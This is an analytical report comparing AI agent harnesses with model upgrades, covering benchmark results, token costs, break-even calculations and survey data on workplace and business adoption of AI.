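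Lee and colleagues are often quoted as saying that changing the harness can produce a sixfold difference in performance, but the measurement comes from *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper tested coding agents on 50 tasks from the iPhone app of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks in Cursor and one in OpenCode. Two equally good harnesses would produce a gap that large by chance roughly one time in nine. The tests examined only the text of the code changes and never ran the app. Across all the agents, 54% of failures came from missing feature flags, the switches the company uses to turn new features on and off. Telling the agents about this practice might prevent many of these failures.

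Lee and colleagues' own improvements were much smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, their automatically designed harness beat the strong one it started from by 1.7 points with Opus 4.6 and 3.9 points with Haiku 4.5, and they too designed and scored it on the same tasks. They tested their harness for olympiad-level mathematics, which looks up similar solved problems, on 200 problems not used to design it. Average accuracy across five models rose from 34.1% to 38.8%, but an ordinary keyword search achieved most of that improvement. The gain from a harness therefore depends heavily on what it replaces.

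Endor Labs, a software security company, tests whether AI agents can write code that works and avoids known security flaws. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 produced working code for 87.2% of tasks in Cursor but 61.5% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Endor Labs has since revised its scoring, so the table gives slightly different scores, taken from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The harness made little difference to security, with revised scores of 24.0% in Cursor and 22.4% in Codex.

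Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex but at least one other model-harness combination solved. The older GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which suggests a weakness in the harness. In many of these cases the agent had written a security feature but hadn't connected it properly to the rest of the program.

This doesn't make Cursor the better choice in general. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) found that the model did worse in Cursor than in Claude Code, partly because of timeouts. By September, GPT-6 Astra in Codex was just behind the leader, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* found that some models remember published fixes from their training. The scores therefore don't measure programming ability alone.

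Li and colleagues tested whether one harness suits every model, using 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 tasks from the newer Terminal-Bench 4, the harness determined which of two leading models looked better.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |
| The model developer's own | 49% | 56% |

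PI is a very simple harness with four tools. It suited GPT-6 Astra, which set its own time limits on most commands, but not models that rely on the harness to catch commands that run too long. The researchers ran each task only once, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the gap between 36 tasks for Claude in OpenHands and 19 in PI is less likely to be. A firm that changes its model should therefore test its harness again, even if the old combination worked well.

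### What a harness costs in tokens

An agent's token use grows faster than the number of steps, because the harness usually sends the whole conversation again with every call. If the first call contains b tokens and each step adds k more, the total input over n calls is:

Total input = n × b + k × n(n − 1)/2

If the first call uses 5,000 input tokens and each later call uses 1,000 more than the one before, a job of 20 calls uses 290,000 input tokens and a job of 40 calls uses 980,000, more than three times as many. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the average task involved about 22,000 tokens of new text, but the models processed 338,000.

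Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, a practice called caching, which works only if the beginning of the text stays the same. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* describes a version of Claude Code that broke this condition. The system could reuse only 29.8% of the text, compared with 97.4% in a corrected version. The model and the work were unchanged, so a firm could notice the fault only through slower responses and a higher bill.

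imec, a Belgian research centre, ran two open-weight models in three popular harnesses on 64 coding tasks. The number of tasks solved hardly varied, from 28 to 33, but the cost sometimes did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks for $22.80 in rented computing, while Claude Code solved 32 for $45. Claude Code sent the model two and a half times as much text. With Qwen3.8-27B, all three harnesses cost between about $9 and $10.

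imec gives the range as $0.35 to $0.70 per solved task, but its totals produce those figures only when divided by all 64 tasks. The cost per solved task was about $0.69 in Codex and $1.41 in Claude Code. Agents in PI also sometimes repeated the same text until imec's system stopped them after four hours. imec left these runs out of its comparison, though a real customer would have had to pay for them.

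Higher spending often didn't improve results in the other tests either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. On office-style work with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost three times as much as a harness called OpenClaw but fully completed only 25% of tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 31%. Nanobot often looked up the same evidence again instead of continuing the task.

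### Office work and everyday requests

*Harness-Bench* is the most useful of these tests for a firm outside software. Yao and colleagues built its 300 tasks from user logs and public workflows. The tasks include cleaning sales data, reviewing expenses and collecting documents. Programs score the finished files and give partial credit, but a task scores zero if the agent discloses sensitive data or does something forbidden.

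The researchers ran 274 of the tasks with ten models in seven harnesses. For every model except Qwen3.8-27B, the average scores in the best and worst harness were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. No harness was best for every model. To avoid tuning to the test, the researchers chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested it on another. Choosing a harness for each model raised the share of fully completed tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using the same harness for every model.

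These gains are modest because every harness in the comparison already gave the model tools and ran it in a loop. A bare chat model would score close to zero, since it can't open or change a file. Adding a reasonable harness therefore helps much more than upgrading from a reasonable harness to the best one, but almost all the experiments measure the upgrade.

Even with good harnesses, agents left a lot of work unfinished. About half of all attempts scored at least 80 out of 100, but only a quarter completed everything. In one review of expense claims, 64 of 70 combinations of model and harness made the right main decisions, but 21 of those 64 left a required exception out of the record. Similarly, the mailbox agent might match all 40 invoices correctly but not record why it accepted a price difference, which an auditor would want to know.

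*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 200 tasks from real sessions on Baidu's agent platform, added common problems such as missing programs, failing networks and irrelevant files, and tested four models in five harnesses. The results again depended on the combination of model and harness, and the agents were weak at planning, recovering from failures and checking their own work. A language model did much of the grading, so small differences in the results are less reliable.

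Companies that sell these products make larger claims. NVIDIA reports that after LangChain tuned a harness for its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model matched the best closed models on business tasks at a tenth of the cost. The benchmark was LangChain's own, so buyers should repeat the comparison on their own work.

These results provide little evidence about the requests people make most often. Niu and colleagues removed single-message sessions as too simple. Researchers have built tests of customer-service conversations (τ-bench) and everyday tasks on live websites (ClawBench), but according to Yao and colleagues, each used only one harness, so they don't measure what a different one would add. Li and colleagues came closest with TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general computer tasks that includes the shopping and picture-editing examples. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored between 61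 and 66 out of 100 across five harnesses, a much narrower range than on the hard command-line tasks.

Planning and helper agents add little when the user wants a recipe or a polite email. Memory might help more, because a good answer depends on who in the household is allergic to nuts or how formally the user writes to a particular client. But benchmark tasks usually start with no history, and Li and colleagues added no memory beyond each harness's defaults. Memory is therefore the part of a harness most likely to improve an everyday request, but among the parts researchers have tested least.

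## Whether to invest in the harness or in a stronger model

A firm whose AI system fails too often can buy a stronger model or improve the harness around the one it has. A company that develops models faces a similar choice between training a larger model and working on its products. The developer can spread either cost over millions of customers, so an improvement may be worth making for the developer but not for the firm.

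### The developer's choice

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends $300 million on a training run and the model handles 100 billion tasks. The training costs 0.3 cents per task. If a firm spends $24,000 on a harness and runs 120,000 tasks through it, the harness costs 20 cents per task. Because the developer spreads its spending over many more tasks, it can justify very expensive work for a small gain in general ability. That gain also reaches customers whose needs the developer doesn't know about.

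Improving the harness reaches fewer people than improving the model, but it can help them more. To check whether an office manager is free on Thursday, ChatGPT needs access to the manager's calendar, which no amount of training can provide. OpenAI's plan for 2026 consisted mostly of harness work.

Work on the harness and work on the model also help each other. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, describes a cycle in which developers find a technique that works in a harness, add it to the product and then train the next model to use it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that a good harness can also produce training examples. *Harness-Zero* (2026) argues for moving a harness's gains into the model, because otherwise they stay tied to that harness and a general-purpose agent needs either one compromise harness or a collection of specialised ones.

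A developer will train a model in skills that many customers need, such as editing files. It has little reason to train one on a single wholesaler's product codes, so the wholesaler has to do that work. Few buyers could train a frontier model themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the huge cost as one reason for research groups to build harnesses instead. Speed is another, since a group can change and retest a harness much faster than it can retrain a model.

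### A firm's break-even calculation

In another invented example, a firm has 10,000 tasks a month and a system that succeeds on 80% of them. Each failure costs $5 in staff time and corrections. A stronger model would succeed on 88% and cost 30 cents more per task. Alternatively, the firm could spend $24,000 on a harness that raises the present model's success rate to 90% and adds 5 cents per task. The firm expects the harness to last 12 months, so the building cost comes to $2,000 a month.

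| Per month | Stronger model | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Failures avoided | 800 | 1,000 |
| Saving on failures | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra running cost | $3,000 | $500 |
| Building cost | None | $2,000 |
| Net gain | $1,000 | $2,500 |

The general formula is:

Monthly gain = N × (g × F − c) − B/L

N is the number of tasks a month, g the rise in the success rate, F the cost of a failure, c the extra cost per task, B the cost of building the harness and L the number of months it lasts. The harness is the better investment in this example, but it loses money if the firm has fewer tasks or if a new model soon makes it obsolete.

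| Situation | Stronger model, per month | Better harness, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks, harness lasts 12 months | +$1,000 | +$2,500 |
| 2,000 tasks, harness lasts 12 months | +$200 | −$1,100 |
| 10,000 tasks, harness lasts 4 months | +$1,000 | −$1,500 |

At 10,000 tasks a month, the harness takes just over five months to pay for itself and almost seven to overtake the stronger model. At 2,000 tasks, it would take more than two years to pay for itself. The example also leaves out upkeep, and spending $1,500 a month on an engineer's time would cancel the harness's advantage over the stronger model.

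Buying both may not be worth the cost. The stronger model removes 40% of failures and the harness removes half. If these effects are independent, the two together succeed on 94% of tasks. For a firm that already has the harness, the stronger model would prevent another 400 failures, which would save $2,000, but the upgrade costs $3,000. It would save more than it costs only if the combination succeeded on more than 96% of tasks. If each failure cost $20 instead of $5, the same upgrade would save $8,000.

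The price of the stronger model is the number most likely to change. If the cost difference fell from 30 cents to 15, the two options would be equally good. At the rate Epoch AI estimates the cost of a given level of ability is falling, that would take a little over three months, though by then the firm could also run its harness on a cheaper model.

A firm can also rent a harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic runs the agent loop and the infrastructure beneath it, while the customer supplies the task, the context and the knowledge of its field, according to a summary of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026). Suppose a rented harness raised success to only 87% but cost 10 cents a task, with nothing to build. It would net the same $2,500 a month as the custom one, and at 2,000 tasks a month it would still net $500. Small firms therefore have more reason to rent than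 to build.

### Comparing the two upgrades

Only a few studies measure the effects of changing the harness and upgrading the model on the same tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in several coding harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness moved the success rate by up to 8 percentage points, and upgrading the model moved it by 4 to 10. With so few tasks, nearly all the differences in success rate between harnesses could be due to chance. The harness affected cost much more than the model did. Tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold between harnesses and at most 1.3-fold between models. One harness, OpenCode, kept calling the model without doing anything, and the user had to wait and pay for each call.

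A 40-fold difference in tokens wouldn't usually mean a 40-fold difference in the bill, because providers discount text they have recently processed. But token use is still the largest difference between these products, and a buyer who compared only success rates would miss it.

On the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Hu and colleagues found that the choice of harness and the choice of model had similar effects on success. The best and worst harnesses for the same model were 19.4 points apart, and the best and worst Claude models in the same harness were 22.8 points apart. Both figures compare extremes, so a typical change of harness or model would make much less difference.

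METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides better evidence for buying a stronger model, because METR assigned models to people at random. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to a new job. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, that saves about $360, enough to cover a large difference in token prices. However, this was a pilot with one hard task, so it provides little evidence about everyday work such as processing invoices.

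Anthropic suggests, based on its usage data, that the product is likely to matter more than the model. In June 2026 it rated how much of the decision-making people left to Claude, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code sessions run on Opus far more often, so Anthropic repeated the comparison using only conversations with Sonnet, its mid-range model. The difference was still 0.26 points.

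That comparison doesn't prove that Claude Code causes people to delegate more, because users chose which product to open. Someone who already trusts AI with a whole job will tend to pick Claude Code, and someone who wants to think a problem through will tend to pick chat. Keeping the model the same doesn't remove this difference between users. The scale also measures delegation, not success, so an agent that wrote a bad report without supervision would still score highly. A fair test would randomly assign people to the two products, as METR did with its two models.

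### The dispute over how long harness gains last

In the break-even example, the harness is the better investment if it lasts a year but a mistake if it lasts four months. People who build AI systems disagree about which lifespan is more realistic.

Osmani, a software engineer, expects harness work to remain worthwhile. In Osmani's view, most of the gap between what models can do and what people see them do comes from the harness, and engineers should respond to each mistake by adding a rule or check that keeps it from recurring. The argument is strongest once a model is good enough for the task, because many of the remaining failures then come from an unchecked answer or from a missing file that a stronger model would lack too.

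On the other side, the engineer McAteer (2026) writes in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that models keep absorbing the harness into their weights. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made a similar, well-known argument in 2019. His "bitter lesson" from the history of AI was that general methods of search and learning overtake systems built on people's knowledge of a subject as computing power grows. If the same applies to harnesses, each new model will reduce the value of careful work on planning steps and teams of agents.

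Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example of how a harness's assumptions go stale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up a job too early as it neared its context limit, the amount of text it can process at once. Summarising the conversation wasn't enough to fix this, according to Anthropic, so its engineers made the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent with a handover note. The same harness later ran Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't need these resets. Osmani also wrote workarounds for the problem and found that newer models made them dead code within six months.

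In the break-even example, a harness that lasted six months would earn $3,000 in total, half as much as the stronger model. But in these cases newer models made only parts of a harness obsolete, so a firm may not have to replace everything at once.

The best evidence for the bitter lesson comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. They used 30 machine-learning competitions in which an agent has 24 hours to build a program that makes accurate predictions from data. Specialised harnesses for this work include features such as search trees, memory systems and teams of agents. The researchers compared four such harnesses with Malena, their own simple harness, which runs one long session with a handful of tools.

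With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, the simple harness Malena would have earned a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best specialised harness. Brilliantov and colleagues found that, across all the models, no specialised harness won significantly more medals than Malena. They also added parts to Malena one at a time, and none improved its results significantly. Three agents that could message one another won medals in 33.3% of a smaller set of competitions, while a single agent won them in 55.7%.

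The basic harness still mattered a great deal, since letting the model read files and run its own code, instead of only replying in a chat, had a larger effect than anything else the researchers tested. The results therefore count only against elaborate harnesses. The competitions also suit a simple agent unusually well because it can test its predictions on part of the data and see at once whether a change helped. The researchers developed Malena themselves, and they had the budget for only three or four full-length runs per task.

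Malena's simplicity also raised token costs. With GLM 5.2, a typical run cost $12.12 in Malena and $1.95 in a harness called AiScientist, because Malena kept sending the model the run's whole history. The difference hardly mattered here because renting the hardware for a day cost at least $24, but a sixfold difference would matter for office work that doesn't need such hardware.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Brilliantov et al., 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness, Qwen Code, with the same model and found that later releases were not significantly better. The study ran each release twice on each of 50 tasks, so it could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. It still suggests that months of active development don't guarantee a better result.

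### METR's tests of time horizons

Engineers have often suspected that METR underestimates models because it runs them in its own general harnesses. In February, METR (2026) checked this by also running two models in their developers' coding products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, in which one agent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

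Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon. When METR repeatedly drew random samples of its results and recalculated the horizons, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, no better than chance, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Earlier trials with other Anthropic and OpenAI models hadn't shown major improvements either.

Products that programmers like may have done no better because developers designed them for people who check in regularly, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work for a user who wasn't there. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

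METR cautions that its versions of the two products were rough and that a GPT-5 model trained specifically for Codex might have done better. Extra computing probably wouldn't have changed the result for Claude Code, since quadrupling its token budget made almost no difference.

The tests also weaken the argument that a model works best in the harness it trained with. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored higher on hard command-line tasks in somebody else's harness than in its own developer's. Still, Osmani reports that training with a harness makes models sensitive to its details, so that even a change in how a file-editing tool works can cause strange errors.

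METR compared competent harnesses with one another, so its finding doesn't apply to a firm whose staff still paste text into a chat window. The finding is also consistent with the large differences on other benchmarks, where some harnesses were a poor fit for the model or the task.

### Harnesses that models build

If harness gains depended entirely on one model's weaknesses, they would disappear when a firm switched models. Researchers tested this in several 2026 papers, including *HarnessCompass*, *AutoSaddler*, *MemoHarness*, *Agentic Harness Engineering* and *Harness^2*. They had a model improve a harness automatically, then ran the finished harness with other models.

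| Harness | Developed with | Then used with | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.8 points |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +5.6 points |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | GPT-5.4 | Five other models | +2.3 to +10.1 points |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | +3.8 to +23.3 points |
| *Harness^2*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Three other models | +0.3 to +17.3 points |

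Every model improved, so these harnesses did more than fix one model's weaknesses. But each group was testing its own method, and some compared it with a very bare harness that was easy to beat.

Most of these tests move a harness to a model from another company or to a cheaper one. *Harness^2* includes a test closer to an ordinary upgrade, from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash. With the newer model, the harness added only 0.3 points on coding but 6.4 on office tasks. This is one result from one line of models, but it suggests that harness gains may last longer in office work than in coding, which developers train their models heavily for.

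The gains in *Agentic Harness Engineering* were smaller for stronger models, probably because they could work out the same coordination for themselves. *MemoHarness* gives a similar explanation for its smallest gain, which was with GPT-4.1. That explanation is less convincing because GPT-4.1 is an old model and may have been too weak to use the harness well.

A harness that works with several models may not be the best for each. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Codex gave the best average results for two open-weight models on software repairs, and OpenCode gave the best results for two others. A firm that changes models can probably keep its old harness while it tests others.

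Automatic improvement could also change the break-even calculation by making harnesses cheaper to build. In *AutoSaddler*, a strong model improved the harness and a cheaper one then did the work. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) took the same approach to questions about what other people know or believe. Suppose a firm used a frontier model for a few days to build its harness for $3,000 instead of $24,000. At 10,000 tasks a month, the harness would pay for itself in under a month, and even at 2,000 it would net $650 a month. It would hardly matter if the harness became obsolete after four months.

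Only part of the measured gains can be expected to carry over to new work. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes some of the gain to overfitting and some to extra computing at each run, and at most the remainder could carry over. In the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness from *HarnessCompass* added 8 points on the tasks used to develop it and 3.4 points on new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an improved harness can raise the average success rate while making the agent less capable on harder problems. For a firm, that could mean fewer mistakes on ordinary invoices and more on disputed ones. A firm should therefore test the harness on some of its own tasks that weren't used in development, and measure results on hard cases separately.

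### Substitutes and complements

A harness and a stronger model are substitutes when having one reduces the gain from the other, and complements when having one increases it. Hu and colleagues found both patterns when they compared more complex harnesses with a minimal one.

| Work and harness | Gain for a weaker model | Gain for a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software problems, OpenHands | +13.6 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | +5.5 points (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
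| Harder repairs, OpenCode | About +6 points (Qwen3-Max) | +2.7 points (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Writing a complete program, OpenCode | No consistent gain (older Qwen models) | +8.8 points (Qwen3.7-Max) |

On repairs, the complex harness and the stronger model were substitutes, since the harness helped the stronger model less. This is only partly because a stronger model has less room to improve, as OpenHands removed about 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures but only 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. The figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* show a similar decline, with the developer's own harness beating a minimal one by 10.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 2 points with the later Gemini 3 Pro.

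Writing a complete program takes far more planning and checking than repairing one. The older models couldn't use the extra tools reliably, so the harness helped a stronger model more on this task. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained their models heavily on repairs, which would leave less room for a harness to improve them.

Both effects can appear within one family of models. On the harder repairs, OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the intermediate V3 and V3.1 considerably, and added only 0.6 points to V4 Pro. R1 was probably too weak to use the harness, and V4 Pro hardly needed it. A firm using a model in the middle of that range would get the most from harness work.

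Training can make a simple harness more valuable while making an elaborate one redundant. Brilliantov and colleagues compared the preview and final versions of DeepSeek's V4 models, which had similar foundations but different amounts of training as coding agents. Being able to run code, instead of only writing it in a chat, clearly helped the final versions but gave the preview versions almost no gain. The researchers hypothesize that "post-training ate the harness", meaning that later training has taught models to search, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which harnesses used to handle.

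A model may not be able to absorb everything a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model can be able to perform every step of a harness's procedure and still be unable to reproduce the overall result. Training a model of the same size to imitate the harness may then fail, and the model might have to be larger or reason for longer. The buyer could then pay for the absorbed harness through a higher price or more reasoning tokens.

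Firms can use this distinction to decide which parts of a harness to pay for. Instructions to plan carefully, reminders to keep going and fixed rules for searching make up for skills that the current model lacks and the next one may have. A stronger model is less likely to remove the need for access to the purchase orders, a limit on which payments an agent can make or a check against the ledger. It may even make access more valuable, because it can do more with the files.

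Harness parts that manage long conversations fall somewhere in between. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a coding agent to 20,480 tokens of context and gave it 169 software problems. A harness that shortened old results and stepped in when the agent got stuck raised complete solutions from 43 to 72, and the same harness, unchanged, helped three other models. Jobs that don't fit into the context will always need some such system, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* argues. But several current models can take in a million tokens, so many office jobs now fit.

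A stronger model is usually easier to test first, since a firm can run a few hundred of its failed tasks through one in an afternoon. If most of them still fail because a file was missing or nobody had written down a rule, the money should go to the harness. After each upgrade, the firm can rerun the same tasks with one part of the harness switched off at a time to find out which parts it no longer needs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats removing parts as a normal part of the work, and doing so leaves the firm with less to maintain.

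## How widely and how deeply AI is used, and why

Adoption figures measure three different things. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, depth is what they use it for and how often, and results are what they gain from it. If everyone in an office asks a chatbot one question a month, the office has complete breadth, hardly any depth and probably no results. Headlines mostly report breadth because it is the easiest to measure.

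### How many workers use AI, and how often

The polling company Gallup regularly surveys a random panel of US employees. It counts employees as users if they use AI at work at least a few times a year, and as frequent users if they use it at least a few times a week. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the figures for August 2026, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives those for a year earlier.

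| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

The share of employees who use AI only occasionally was 22% in 2025 and 21% in 2026, so all of the net growth was in frequent use. Still, fewer than one in three users uses AI every day. The half of American workers who are said to use AI include people who have used it only a few times this year.

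Daily use also varies a lot by industry. It reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

Frequent AI users say they now spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they make (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). That is what one would expect if people hand over parts of their existing tasks and leave the rest of the job as it was. In the second quarter of 2026, workers most often used AI for writing, research and problem-solving, but those who used it for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

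### How many businesses use AI

Estimates for businesses range from a quarter to more than two-thirds, mainly because researchers ask different questions of different firms.

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about AI in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for payroll questions now counts as a user but wouldn't have before. The jump in AI use between the two series therefore comes largely from the change in wording.

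On the broader question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) gives a much higher figure, apparently based on Ramp's card customers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, gives an even higher one.

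| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| US employees who say their organisation has integrated AI | 49% |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | More than half |
| US, UK, German and Australian firms that actively use AI, according to their executives | 69% |

The Census Bureau gives every business equal weight regardless of size, and small firms use AI less. By October, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees were using it, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Large employers account for so many jobs that when only a quarter of businesses have adopted AI, those businesses can employ about half of all workers.

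These figures are a poor guide to how deeply firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A firm whose managers use AI that much counts as an adopter, just as one that has rebuilt its customer service around agents does.

Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. The share of firms with at least $1 billion in revenue that were scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller firms stayed at 22%, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). But few firms are scaling agents in any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all firms in the same survey were doing so in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

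### Time saved and profits

The consulting firm McKinsey collected 1,719 survey responses from 97 nations in May and June 2026. In its report *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), published in August, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. The share of organisations scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year. But only 37% of organisations reported any positive contribution to earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier, as a McKinsey partner says in ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*.

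The 37% is weak evidence about how much firms have gained, because respondents gave their own impressions and it is hard to say how much of a company's profit comes from AI. A firm could save 1% of its costs and not notice. Still, the figure suggests that few firms have gained so much that they couldn't miss it. Yotzov and colleagues found the same thing in a different sample, with nine in ten executives reporting no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a modest 1.4% on average over the next three.

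Part of the explanation is that a few workers account for most of the time saved. In a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026), 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month, and 33% both did so and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said they saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

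Suppose a firm has 100 workers, using invented figures that fit this pattern. Nine save 10 hours a week each, 24 save three hours each, and the other 67 save nothing. The firm saves 162 hours a week, or about 4% of its working time, and more than half of that comes from nine people. If the 24 spend their three hours answering email more carefully, the company's accounts won't show a gain from them. Yet all 33 people who saved time could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made them more productive.

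Few employees in AI-adopting organisations report large effects from AI. In Gallup's survey, 65% of them say it has had a positive effect on their own productivity, but only 17% call that effect extremely positive, and 14% strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done in their organisation. Gallup contrasts the 65% with the 14%, which exaggerates the difference because "strongly agree" is a much stricter standard than "positive".

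Surveys of users also make AI look more beneficial than it is. People who use it at work were more likely to have good jobs already, as Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, a report on another Gallup poll. Some of the difference in satisfaction or output between users and non-users would therefore exist without AI.

### What OpenAI's sevenfold gap measures

In *Ending the Capability Overhang*, published in January 2026, OpenAI tried to measure depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, which it calls "thinking capabilities". It compared only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay the same price and have the same automatic access to reasoning models. The subscriber at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a power user, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber.

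Power users also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. If both figures describe the same people, power users sent a little over twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber and over five times as many per message, even without counting Codex or the API.

This is good evidence that people with the same product at the same price use it very differently, so access alone can't explain shallow use. It is much weaker evidence of wasted potential. Nearly every product has some customers who use it far more than most, and the ratio between heavy and typical use doesn't show how much typical customers would gain by using it more. Reasoning tokens measure the model's effort, so a subscriber who spends an evening having the model rework a fantasy football team can look like a power user, while a tax adviser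 who asks one precise question doesn't. If the next model needs half as many tokens for the same answer, the token count will fall even though users are no worse off.

Heise online criticised OpenAI for treating people who use more AI reasoning as more productive. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would use more features and save more time anyway, so the survey can't show that persuading everyone else to use them would have the same effect.

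OpenAI also reports that, among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, leading countries use three times as many thinking capabilities per person as lagging ones. "Per person" is misleading because OpenAI's *The EU's AI Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the measure as the reasoning tokens used by a country's median active Plus subscriber. The measure therefore excludes free users and people who don't use ChatGPT.

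In one hypothetical country, 10% of adults subscribe and each subscriber uses 100 units of reasoning a month. In another, 0.5% subscribe and each uses 300. The second country leads by three to one on OpenAI's measure, but it uses 1.5 units per adult, compared with 10 in the first.

Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use in OpenAI's data. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be unusually intensive users. Anthropic has seen the same pattern with Claude, whose use is more complex in some poorer countries because early adopters still make up most of the users. A government would therefore learn little from this ranking about whether its citizens benefit from AI.

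### Mollick and Lambert

Ethan Mollick and Nathan Lambert wrote about the gap in September 2026 and reached very different conclusions about how much ordinary people are missing.

Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, argues that people barely use current models' abilities and often don't understand them. Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, asked GPT-6 Astra for a book trailer without saying how to make it. The model used the 3D animation program Blender, wrote a script, added voices and music, and delivered a film 45 minutes later. Mollick hadn't known it could use Blender. Mollick thinks people get more from AI if they have deep knowledge of a subject, wide knowledge of many others, taste, and initiative. An expert can see where the answer is wrong, and someone who knows a little about design can ask for things the model wouldn't offer unprompted.

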